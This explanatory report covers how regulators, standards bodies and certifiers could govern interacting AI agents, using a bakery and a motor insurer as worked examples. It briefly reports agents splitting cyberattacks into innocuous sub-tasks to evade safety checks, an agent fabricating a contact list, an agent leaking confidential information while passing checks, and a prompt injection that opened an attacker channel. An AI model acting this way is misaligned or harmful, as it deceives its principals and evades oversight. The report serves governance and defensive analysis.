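# Governing Multi-Agent AI Deployments: Regulators, Standards, Certification and Information-Sharing

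## Background: AI agents and the institutions that could govern them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by planning a step, acting through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observing the result and repeating. Most agents in commercial use run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Companies use them to write code, process documents and answer customers. As more firms do so, their agents begin to interact, and two agents can cause harm together even if each follows its own firm's rules. Regulators, security agencies, standards bodies and certifiers all have some claim to govern these interactions, but none has overall responsibility for them.

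### What makes a deployment multi-agent

An agent runs in a loop, unlike a program that answers once and stops. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe its parts. The language model plans. Software around it, the harness, turns the model's output into actions, feeds the outcomes back in, and can hold an action until a person approves it. A further layer, the scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and other services. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint paper from NIST, NSA and CISA (the US standards institute, signals-intelligence agency and civilian cybersecurity agency), defines agents in much the same way. But Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, found no settled definition and wrote about what agents do instead, so anyone reading a rule about "agents"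 has to check which systems its drafters meant.

The provider builds or supplies an agent, the deployer puts it to use, and the principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A deployment is multi-agent when two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows, whoever runs them. The channel between them is called a link. Reid and colleagues count as links a call from one program to another, a message in plain English, and a file that both agents read and write. Two running copies of one design count as two agents, because each works from its own context.

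A bakery chain and its flour wholesaler might each use an AI agent. Every night, the bakery's agent checks the stock, asks the wholesaler for a price and delivery date, and places orders, each below a spending limit. The wholesaler's agent looks up the warehouse figures and replies, with a warning if flour is running low. The two firms might connect their agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents in different organisations can find one another, agree permissions, exchange messages and hand over tasks. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compares A2A's role to that of HTTP, the protocol web browsers and servers use to communicate.

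Now suppose a lorry is late. The wholesaler's agent warns its customers that flour is low. The bakery's agent, which has been told that never running out comes first, doubles its order. The wholesaler's agent counts the bigger order as demand, lowers its stock forecast and sends a sharper warning, so the bakery's agent orders again. Every order stays under the limit and every warning matches the warehouse figures, but by four in the morning the bakery has bought six weeks of flour and the wholesaler has none for its smaller customers.

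### Why governing each agent does not govern the group

Neither company would have found this fault by testing its own agent, because the fault is in the loop between the two agents. Reid and colleagues give three reasons for governing agents as a group, and the first is that interaction produces kinds of failure that a lone agent cannot have. The flour loop is a mild case. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) cites research in which agents that had each passed as safe carried out cyberattacks by splitting them into harmless-looking sub-tasks.

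An investigator also can't always trace the failure to one agent. Reid and colleagues define attribution as establishing which agents and principals caused an outcome. With a single agent, this is mostly record-keeping. In the flour case, someone has to obtain two companies' logs, line them up and reconstruct the night's events, and will still find no faulty step. There is therefore no single responsible agent to retrain or replace.

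The remaining reason is that ordinary mistakes can pass from one agent to the next. If the wholesaler's agent misreads a 25-kilogram sack as 2.5 kilograms, the bakery's agent orders ten times too many sacks, and an accounting agent then pays for them. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the damage as the probability of an error multiplied by the number of steps. This rule of thumb works only while the product is small. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 20 steps, a 1% error rate gives an 18% chance of failure, close to the rule of thumb's 20%, but a 5% error rate gives 64%, compared with the rule of thumb's 100%. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because companies run many copies of one agent and, as Reid and colleagues note, a design flaw then appears in every copy at once.

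These problems are less new than they sound. Supply-chain researchers have long studied the human version of the flour loop, which they call the bullwhip effect. Reid and colleagues concede that many multi-agent failures only spread or enlarge single-agent ones, and that many established controls still work well: narrow permissions, separate people to request and approve a payment, audit trails, and checks on suppliers. Other controls do not carry over, because they depend on human speed or motives. A human buyer takes days to over-order and may become suspicious in that time, whereas two agents can do it overnight, and the threat of dismissal does not deter an agent. There is little evidence on how often such failures occur in practice.

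### One failure, four descriptions

A safety engineer looking at the flour case sees two controllers reacting to each other with nothing to damp them. The engineer then asks what would have stopped it, such as a cap on the night's total as well as on each order, a pause after the third repeat, or a trial of both agents together before either went live.

A security specialist will ask whether somebody could cause the same buying on purpose, since a forged shortage warning would have set it off too. They will also ask how the bakery's agent checked who had sent the warning, and what else an intruder could have bought with that agent's credentials.

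The lawyer is concerned with the invoice, and has to work out whether the agent's orders bound the bakery and, if they did, whether the bakery can recover anything from the wholesaler, whose warnings were accurate. The lawyer also has to consider whether the small customers who got no flour have a claim against anyone. Mohanty lists liability among the unresolved issues for agents, with no settled way to divide it among the firms that build, supply and use them.

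An economist would look to incentives to explain why nobody had fixed the problem beforehand. The wholesaler sold more flour than usual that night, and part of the loss fell on customers who had no say in how either agent worked. A joint trial would have cost both firms money, with much of the benefit going to others. Private parties typically spend too little on safety under these conditions.

These answers call for different remedies from different institutions. The engineer's joint trial needs a test method that both firms accept. The security question requires a way for one company to verify the identity of another's agent. If the economist is right, neither will become widespread until someone with the power to require it does so.

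### Who can compel and who can only advise

| Institution | What it can do | Force over a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators of software and AI products, such as data protection authorities and the bodies that enforce the EU AI Act | Demand documents, impose fines, order a product off the market | Compels, in any industry the law reaches |
| Sector regulators, such as financial supervisors and aviation authorities | Grant, restrict and withdraw licences; inspect firms | Compels, within one industry |
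| Security agencies | Publish guidance, issue warnings, help victims of attacks | Mostly advises |
| Standards bodies | Write technical specifications | Advises |
| Certifiers | Test or audit against a specification; issue or refuse a certificate | None, unless a law or a buyer demands the certificate |
| Accreditors | Check that certifiers are competent; withdraw recognition | Indirect, through the certifiers |
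| Information-sharing bodies | Pass warnings about threats and failures between members | Usually none beyond the membership terms |

Security agencies have less authority than their guidance suggests, since it reads like a list of orders. NIST, NSA and CISA describe all ten of their joint practices as voluntary. CISA can issue binding directives, but only to federal civilian agencies. Some information-sharing bodies are industry groups, and governments set up others. For example, a US executive order of June 2026 establishes a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to the machine-written summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA.

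Regulation, standards, certification and accreditation are different things, though people often use the words loosely. For example, a regulation might require companies to keep records of what their agents do. A standard would specify which events and timestamps to record and how long to keep them. A certifier would inspect a company's records and state that they meet the standard, and an accreditor would already have examined the certifier and found it fit to do this. Showing that a product or system meets set requirements is called conformity assessment. For many products, the law lets the maker do the assessment itself and sign a declaration.

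A standard starts out voluntary, and there are three common ways for it to become binding.

Law is the most direct way to get companies to follow a standard. A legislature can write the standard into a statute or, like the EU, give companies a strong reason to follow it. In the EU, a product that meets a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and officially listed) is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A maker may take another route but must then prove that its product meets them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Companies choose whether to sign, but Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz observe that the code ties its safety commitments to the binding AI Act. Writing in 2025, they expected European standards to replace the code by 2027.

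In some trades, contracts impose requirements that the law does not. Shops that take card payments follow the card industry's data security standard because their agreements with banks and card networks require it. The flour wholesaler could impose a similar requirement on a small scale by refusing orders from any agent that lacks a verifiable identity.

A very large buyer can use its procurement contracts to make suppliers follow a standard. The Pentagon, for example, requires suppliers that hold certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard. NIST has no power to compel those companies, but they risk losing the contract if they don't comply. Courts can also give a standard some force after the fact by treating it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

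### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Since autumn 2026 US federal documents have called AI "super intelligence", or SI, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order has little legal content. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), it defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and exempts old rules, contracts and grants. It also gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory one.

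The term "SI agent" can mislead, since researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. In the joint paper from NIST, NSA and CISA, "SI agent" just means an AI agent, and the bakery's flour-buying agent would fit the definition. Anyone looking for American guidance now has to search for both "AI agent" and "SI agent".

NIST's centre for AI standards began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that it was becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name on the joint paper of 16 October 2026. Its role has barely changed since 2025. Under both later names, it has been industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. It helps industry develop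 voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with developers, so it is one of the institutions that advise.

### How common cross-company deployments are

Deployments that deliberately connect different companies' agents appear to be rare in late 2026. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that multi-agent coordination by design, of any kind, was rare in industry, after consulting people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. Companies had plenty of agents but were not connecting them, apart from coding tools that split a job among temporary worker agents. Customer-facing systems sometimes passed a query from one agent to another, often with only one active at a time. The sample was small, as ten people are thanked in the report for consultation on industry practice.

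Newer evidence supports the finding about company boundaries. *We Have All the Cards* (November 2026) reports a probe of 36.1 million internet domains for Agent Cards, the files that describe an A2A agent to others that might call on it. The probe found 310, about one for every 116,000 domains. This count misses firms that exchange cards privately, and it may include cards that no other company's agent has ever used.

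The figures on the other side are weaker evidence than they appear. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced production use in several industries, but the foundation hosts the project, and an organisation can support a protocol without running anything on it. Production use can also stay within one company. In Schifter's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), the agents on both ends belong to the cloud data company Eon. Even there, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking the question, which would be a bigger problem between companies that don't know each other.

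Inside companies, "rare" may already be out of date. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a trade-press survey in which the median enterprise ran three platforms for coordinating agents, and 21% could not halt runaway agent spending in real time. But a company can run three platforms without connecting the agents on them, and *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes large adopters such as Adobe and Salesforce settling on fewer, more targeted deployments. Mohanty forecasts that agents will be interacting in the hundreds of thousands or millions by the end of 2027, but nothing measured so far comes near that scale between companies.

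All these counts leave out links that nobody designed. Reid and colleagues note that staff members' assistants can already interact through a shared calendar or document, and that consumers' own agents have started to use companies' customer services. A firm that has deployed only one cautious chatbot, without adopting A2A, may therefore be running one side of a multi-agent deployment without knowing it.

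## Mapping a deployment by who governs each link

To find out whether it is in this position, a firm has to trace what its agents can affect and what can affect them, then ask who has authority over both ends of each link. Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, call the boundary that a link crosses the central variable for governance. Their August 2026 framework sorts deployments into three settings according to that boundary. The Australian government funded the work but did not commit to any course of action.

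### Three settings

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and can switch any of them off. It can trust an agent because it knows where the agent came from, and it can apply every control itself.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework of rules. They may write the rules together, or one party, such as the operator of a marketplace, may set them as a condition of entry. Trust between the members depends on this framework. Each organisation controls its own agents, but only the framework can control what passes between them, through contract terms and shared systems such as a common message format. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine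 because both countries follow the same international rules.

Under open governance, no common rules bind the agents. An agent may be unable to determine whom the other agent works for, or whether the other party is an agent. Each side has to verify what it can and distrust the rest. A firm can still protect itself, for instance by tightly limiting what its agent can do. Broader protections, such as a public registry of agent identities, need many parties to act together.

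The setting does not depend on how advanced the agents are. A simple chatbot is in the open setting if it answers strangers' agents, and a fleet of highly autonomous agents is in the singular setting if it operates inside one bank. Risks carry over from each setting to the next. An agent can misread a handoff from another agent in the same firm, and the same error can occur between two firms, where it is harder to trace.

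One line of business can contain all three settings. Reid and colleagues mention an insurance claims example for each: an internal claims pipeline, Allianz's Nemo agent dealing with customers who have accepted terms of use, and claims documents that a customer's own agent may have written. It therefore makes sense to assign a setting to each link rather than to the whole deployment.

### An invented motor insurer

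A hypothetical motor insurer runs five agents. The intake agent receives claims, the assessment agent estimates the damage from photographs, and the fraud agent looks for suspicious patterns. The negotiation agent agrees a repair price with a garage, and the payment agent pays. Each sends the case to the next by message, and all five read and write a shared claim file.

The insurer has contracts with 200 garages, and each garage runs a quoting agent. These agents send quotes to the negotiation agent and post their garages' open repair slots on a calendar that the insurer hosts and all the garages can see. The contracts include some rules for the quoting agents.

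Policyholders and the drivers they have collided with submit claims through a public web form. Some of them have a personal AI agent fill it in, and the form has no field for disclosing this.

### The mapping, step by step

The insurer first lists the agents, with each one's principal and supplier. If it bought the assessment agent from a software company that runs the agent on its own servers, Reid and colleagues would treat the insurer and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so the agent takes one line in the list. The insurer records suppliers because the 200 garages may have bought only four quoting products, and a fault in one product could then affect fifty garages on the same morning. Products from different suppliers can also share errors if they run on the same model. The list should give the number of running copies of each agent too, since the insurer might start forty intake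 agents after a hailstorm.

The next step is to identify the links. Listing everything each agent reads, and who else can write to those sources, is safer than asking each agent's owner whom it communicates with, because the owners' answers will leave out shared files and calendars.

A case that Reid and colleagues describe shows why. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025, one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people kept telling them it did not exist.

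If 1,000 personal agents submit claims in a month, counting shared files raises the insurer's total from 1,204 links to 25,910. The 1,204 are message links: four along the insurer's own chain, 200 with garages and 1,000 with customers. All five of the insurer's agents use the claim file, which connects every pair of them, so the four links become 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. The garages' quotes and the customers' documents also go into the claim file, so all five agents read text that outside agents wrote. The 200 garage links therefore become 1,000, and the 1,000 customer links become 5,000. The calendar connects the garages' agents to one another, which adds 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 links.

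| Agents at the two ends | Links by message | Links including shared files | Setting | Who answers for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer and insurer | 4 | 10 | Singular | The insurer's head of claims |
| Insurer and garage | 200 | 1,000 | Federated | The insurer's repair network manager, with a named person at each garage |
| Garage and garage | 0 | 19,900 | Federated | The insurer, as host of the calendar |
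| Customer and insurer | 1,000 | 5,000 | Open | The insurer, for its own end only |
| Customer and garage | Unknown | Up to 200,000 | Open | Nobody |
| Customer and customer | Unknown | Up to 499,500 | Open | Nobody |

The insurer fully controls ten of the 25,910 links. That ratio makes the insurer look weaker than it is, because the link that releases money matters more than a thousand links that only check a calendar. Links of the same kind can share a row, so nobody has to draw all 25,910 separately.

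The third step is to mark the boundary that each kind of link crosses. A boundary can fall within a company as well as between companies, because Reid and colleagues use "organisation" to mean any unit with its own authority, down to a single team. If the fraud agent belonged to a sister company with its own management, its links to the other four agents might count as federated.

The insurer assigns each link a setting by considering only rules that bind both ends. Its links to the garages are federated because their contracts cover quoting agents. If a contract covered only labour rates and repair quality, the link would be open until someone renegotiated it. A link to a policyholder who logs in and accepts terms for agents could be federated, provided the insurer can rely on those terms being kept. But the other driver in the collision uses the same form and has agreed to no terms, so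 the insurer has to treat all links made through that form as open.

Finally, the insurer names an answerable party for each agent and each link. Reid and colleagues want someone to answer for every agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. Links need a named party too, because in a case like the flour loop no single agent is at fault and both owners can truthfully say that their agent worked. Where the insurer cannot find a name, it should leave the space blank to mark a gap that may need an outside authority.

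### How four practices come under strain

Reid and colleagues pick out four practices that suffer as links cross boundaries: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

Suppose the insurer pays £9,000 for a car door that costs £900. If the error arose among its own five agents, the insurer holds all the logs, though finding the cause may be slow. The search may still fail because the records are incomplete or the decisive step is hard to spot in them. Better record-keeping helps with both problems, but not with a loop that has no decisive step. If the figure came from a garage's agent, the garage holds half the record. The firms cannot combine the two halves unless they have already agreed on common identifiers and on logs that neither can secretly alter. If the figure came from a customer's agent, the insurer may be able to trace it only as far as an email address.

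Authorisation means ensuring that an agent acts with a mandate from its principal. Inside the insurer, the typical failure is what security engineers call a confused deputy. The intake agent has no right to pay anyone, but the payment agent carries out the intake agent's request as if a manager had approved it. The insurer can fix this by having the payment agent itself check for approval.

Mistakes between companies are harder to undo. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer mistakenly gives its purchasing agent a limit of $20,000, then corrects it to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The insurer's negotiation agent could make the same mistake with a garage that has already ordered the parts. In the open setting, the insurer may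 not even be able to tell whether a customer allowed the agent to accept a settlement.

Oversight depends on people keeping up with what agents do and understanding it. Even within one firm, a reviewer who faces hundreds of approvals a day starts to approve by reflex. The insurer can respond by hiring more reviewers or slowing the agents down. Between firms, a harmful pattern may not be visible to any single firm. If the garages' agents all learned to raise their quotes when the calendar fills up, each garage would see only its own prices, and the insurer would notice only if it compared quotes across the network. Something similar has happened without language models. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no explicit channel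 for communicating.

The insurer can evaluate its own five agents by running them together in a test environment. To include the garages' agents, it needs the garages' cooperation. Without that, it has to build stand-ins, which are only as realistic as its guesses about how the real agents work. It cannot know in advance which agents customers will use, so it would be prudent to test against hostile ones.

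### Experiments on interacting agents

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, roughly a third of the failures were miscoordination, in which agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, strayed from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning. This figure is a share of failures and doesn't measure how often such systems fail.

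The share also depends on where researchers look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) applied the 14 types to failures recorded on the code-hosting site GitHub as people built and maintained agent systems, and classified 63% of the failures as matching none of the types. The researchers also checked 50 cases individually and found that 39 did not fit, but this check agreed with the broader classification in only 36 of the 50.

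More recently, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight coders all running on the same model. In one task the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

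The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or from the same team's record on a different task.

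Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but on the recommender they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model reading the transcripts already had each run's outcome. The tests of remedies provide firmer evidence, because the researchers changed the team and measured the results. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's code, and to have the manager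 write down the safety requirements first.

All those agents worked for one principal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for merging code. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models from three companies. The teams usually did worse. On the computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents did nothing, and this problem grew with team size. For one OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

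The clinic results support counting shared files as links. The agents could read and write shared patient notes, and for all but one model, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could.

The problem in the group orders was timing. When a user made a specific request, such as only a side dish, it nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view at checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases. Putting one agent in charge of checkout helped little. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 73% honoured the request with the block, compared with 46% without it.

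The remedies available to the insurer depend on whose agents are involved. It can make one of its own five agents responsible for the whole claim. It cannot put a leader over the agents of 200 garages, but it hosts the calendar and could refuse a booking until the garage's agent has read its messages. With customers' agents, it can add checks only to its own form.

The insurer's dealings with garages most closely resemble a setting in which agents have private information and separate employers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own documents and credentials and could reach the others only by message. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. So if a garage's agent reports a bent chassis, the insurer should not expect its negotiation agent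 to ask for the photograph unless the system forces it to.

A good outcome can also hide bad conduct. In one dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the result, although the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault. An insurer that counts only settled claims would miss the disclosure.

### What simulations cannot show

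None of these experiments gives a failure rate for real deployments. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that conflict, and Paliskara and colleagues chose resources too small for everyone, because agents reveal little about coordination when resources are plentiful. Real claims may involve fewer conflicts or worse ones. Shekkizhar and colleagues say their findings concern which failures occur, not how often.

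The simulations are also short and simple. Running every team design in Paliskara and colleagues' three main environments once takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Few researchers could afford to simulate a year of trading between an insurer and its garages, and some failures may need that long to develop. Reid and colleagues point out that agents adapt to one another over time and that the same starting point can lead to different results, so passing one test proves little. Real firms also have people who notice odd invoices, but they face fraudsters who look for weaknesses, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. The experiments are more useful for deciding what to test for than for estimating risk.

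### Common mapping errors

The most serious error is to assume that a customer or supplier is human. An insurer that tested its five agents with human claimants would probably classify the whole system as singular governance. Reid and colleagues warn against this, because a single customer using an AI browser is enough to change the setting. A supplier may also be an AI agent, even on the phone. The start-up HappyRobot, for example, sells agents that negotiate freight rates by phone and email.

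Signs that a claimant is using an agent include replies within seconds at three in the morning, the same phrases from unrelated claimants, and a rejected claim refiled with small changes until it passes. None of this is proof, because people also use chatbots to write letters. The insurer could ask about agents on its form, but it could not rely on the answers, so it should treat the form as an open link in every case.

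A map can also miss a file that agents share. The sign of this is that several agents repeat a claim nobody can trace to a source, as with the 93 contacts in AI Village.

Some firms will assume that any contract gives them a set of common rules. The mistake tends to surface in a dispute. For example, a garage's agent may mark a repair "authorised" once the customer has agreed to it, while the insurer's agent uses the word only after the fraud check. Both agents fill in the field correctly by their own firm's definition, but the contract doesn't define the word.

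Shared logins cause a different problem. If all five agents use one account, the log records only that "claims-service" approved a payment. Nobody can tell which agent acted, so the name in the last column of the map is of little use.

Maps also go out of date, sometimes while the system is running. An agent that can follow a web address supplied by a stranger can create a link that nobody listed. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this by planting instructions that made an agent open a new chat channel and answer an attacker's bot on it. The usual sign of such a link is traffic to an address not on the map, so the insurer has to compare the map with its network logs regularly. It also has to redo the map whenever an agent gains a new tool.

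## AI, software, data and consumer law that applies in every sector

Once the insurer has its map, it can work out which laws apply to each agent and link. Maran, Gealy and Bisconti (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, recommend starting from much the same inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They then match particular actions to the laws those actions trigger. An agent that emails claimants triggers more legal duties than one that only sorts photographs, even if both run on the same model.

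Suppose the insurer, which pays in pounds, is British and also insures drivers in Ireland. EU law then matters too, because the AI Act can apply to a firm outside the EU when people in the EU use the output of its systems. The table follows the order in which the insurer might check the laws.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems; makers of general-purpose models | Supplying or using AI in the EU, with most duties depending on its purpose | One agent, or several that serve one intended purpose |
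| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of software and connected devices | Putting a product on the EU market | One product, with a little on its effects on others |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly makers of products, including software | Injury, or damage to private property or data | Several products at once, but only after the harm |
| EU and UK data protection law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and their contractors | Any use of personal data | Every link that carries personal data |
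| Competition law | Businesses | Coordination between competitors, or abuse of a dominant position | Interaction between organisations |
| Consumer law | Businesses that deal with consumers | Unfair terms, misleading statements, poor quality | One firm's conduct towards its customers |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Developers of the largest models | Training a model above a computing threshold | One developer's models |
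| Chinese rules on AI services | Providers of AI services to the public | Offering generative AI in China | One service, with standards for links on the way |

### Providers, deployers and models in the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short answer on an official help site, places them under two existing definitions. An AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect its surroundings. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model inside most agents, can perform a wide range of tasks. A typical agent is an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the model's maker and the agent's builder are subject to different sets of rules. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

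A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that builds a system only for itself is also a provider. If the insurer built four of its agents on a bought-in language model, it is both the provider and the deployer of all four.

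The software company behind the assessment agent is its provider. A deployer is whoever decides to use a system and for what purpose, with or without technical control over it. The insurer is therefore the deployer, even though the agent runs on the provider's servers.

By the same reasoning, each garage is the deployer of its own quoting agent. The Commission gives the example of a company that commissions an advert but does not decide how the agency uses AI, so the company is not a deployer. The insurer's contracts set some rules for the quoting agents. If those rules dictated which agent a garage must use and how, the insurer would be much closer to being a deployer itself.

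Policyholders who use a personal agent in private life have no duties as deployers, but the company that supplies the agent still has a provider's duties. A taxi driver who uses the same product to claim for a damaged cab is acting professionally, so this exemption doesn't apply.

### When connecting agents makes a deployer a provider

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), Article 25 of the Act moves a provider's duties to another firm if that firm puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Connecting two ordinary agents could therefore trigger Article 25 if the firm puts the pair to a high-risk use, such as pricing health insurance, but not if their joint purpose remains ordinary.

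A firm can still become a provider under the general definition. If the insurer retrained the vendor's assessment agent on its own claims and put the result into use under its own name, it would be the provider of a new system, and the vendor would remain responsible for the original. It is less clear whether adding a tool, extending the agent's memory or linking it to another agent would have the same effect. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

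*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the distinction between provider and deployer no longer holds in systems of this kind. Its example is a deployer that takes an openly available language model, wraps it in software that runs it in a loop, and connects it to a live database. Under the Act, that deployer seems fairly clearly to be a provider, because it has built an AI system and put it into use. The argument is stronger when two complete agents from different providers together produce a result neither provider designed, because each provider has duties for its own system but nobody has duties for the two combined.

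*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents widen the existing gaps between what model makers, system providers and deployers know. For example, a model's maker may not know that an insurer lets the model approve repairs, and the insurer can't see how the maker trained the model to handle conflicting instructions.

### What the AI Act requires now

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were both running late. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). Most of the Act's other rules, and the powers to enforce them, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission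 (2026). The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

The Omnibus also softened a duty on every provider and deployer. Previously, they had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding. For the insurer, this probably means training its claims handlers.

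The Act's bans also apply, including those on harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. An agent that pressed a confused elderly claimant into accepting a very low settlement could breach them.

Article 50's transparency rules require providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission reads this as also requiring an agent to disclose whom it is acting for. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will deal with people, the agent must identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes.

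This duty protects people, not other agents. The Commission excludes background calls between AI systems when their output isn't meant to reach a person. The insurer's negotiation agent can therefore deal with a garage's agent without identifying itself, unless a mechanic is likely to read the messages.

Article 50 requires the supplier of a personal agent to make the agent identify itself if an insurer's staff are likely to read the claim it submits. But if the insurer has completely automated its intake, there may be nobody for the agent to inform, and the duty may not apply. Oddly, an insurer that automates more of its intake is therefore less able to rely on Article 50 to find out whom it is dealing with.

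One passage in the guidelines comes closer to covering a link between agents. At key steps such as authorisation, an agent should identify itself to the people who instruct it, including when it relies on another AI system's output. So the payment agent should identify itself to the manager who authorises a payment, even if a garage's agent supplied the figure. The passage does not clearly require the payment agent to reveal where the figure came from.

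Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on text their systems generate, with exceptions for short outputs and messages between machines. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the insurer should already be marking the letters its agents write to Irish claimants.

### Whether motor claims are high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to high-risk AI systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses, and its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A motor insurer's claims system would probably fall outside that entry.

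The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 support that expectation on two grounds. They state that the entry doesn't cover car insurance. They also exclude claims management, even in health insurance, because checking whether a claim is valid and how much to pay is neither risk assessment nor pricing. Fraud detection doesn't generally make a system high-risk either.

But a small addition to what the agents are used for could change the answer. Many motor policies include personal accident cover, which the Commission treats as health insurance. If the fraud agent's findings fed into a system that priced that cover for individual drivers, the combination could be high-risk. The insurer couldn't avoid this by dividing the work among several agents, because the draft counts linked agents as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

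The high-risk rules might also apply because of the fraud agent alone. The annex lists emotion recognition separately, so an agent that analysed claimants' voices for signs of stress would probably be covered.

Another entry covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers. A system that scored the insurer's human claims handlers on speed and sent the scores to their managers would be high-risk. It is less clear whether the entry covers garages. If the insurer's system ranked one-person garages and sent less work to the slow ones, a regulator might liken it to one of the Commission's examples, a platform that suspends self-employed tutors when their ratings fall.

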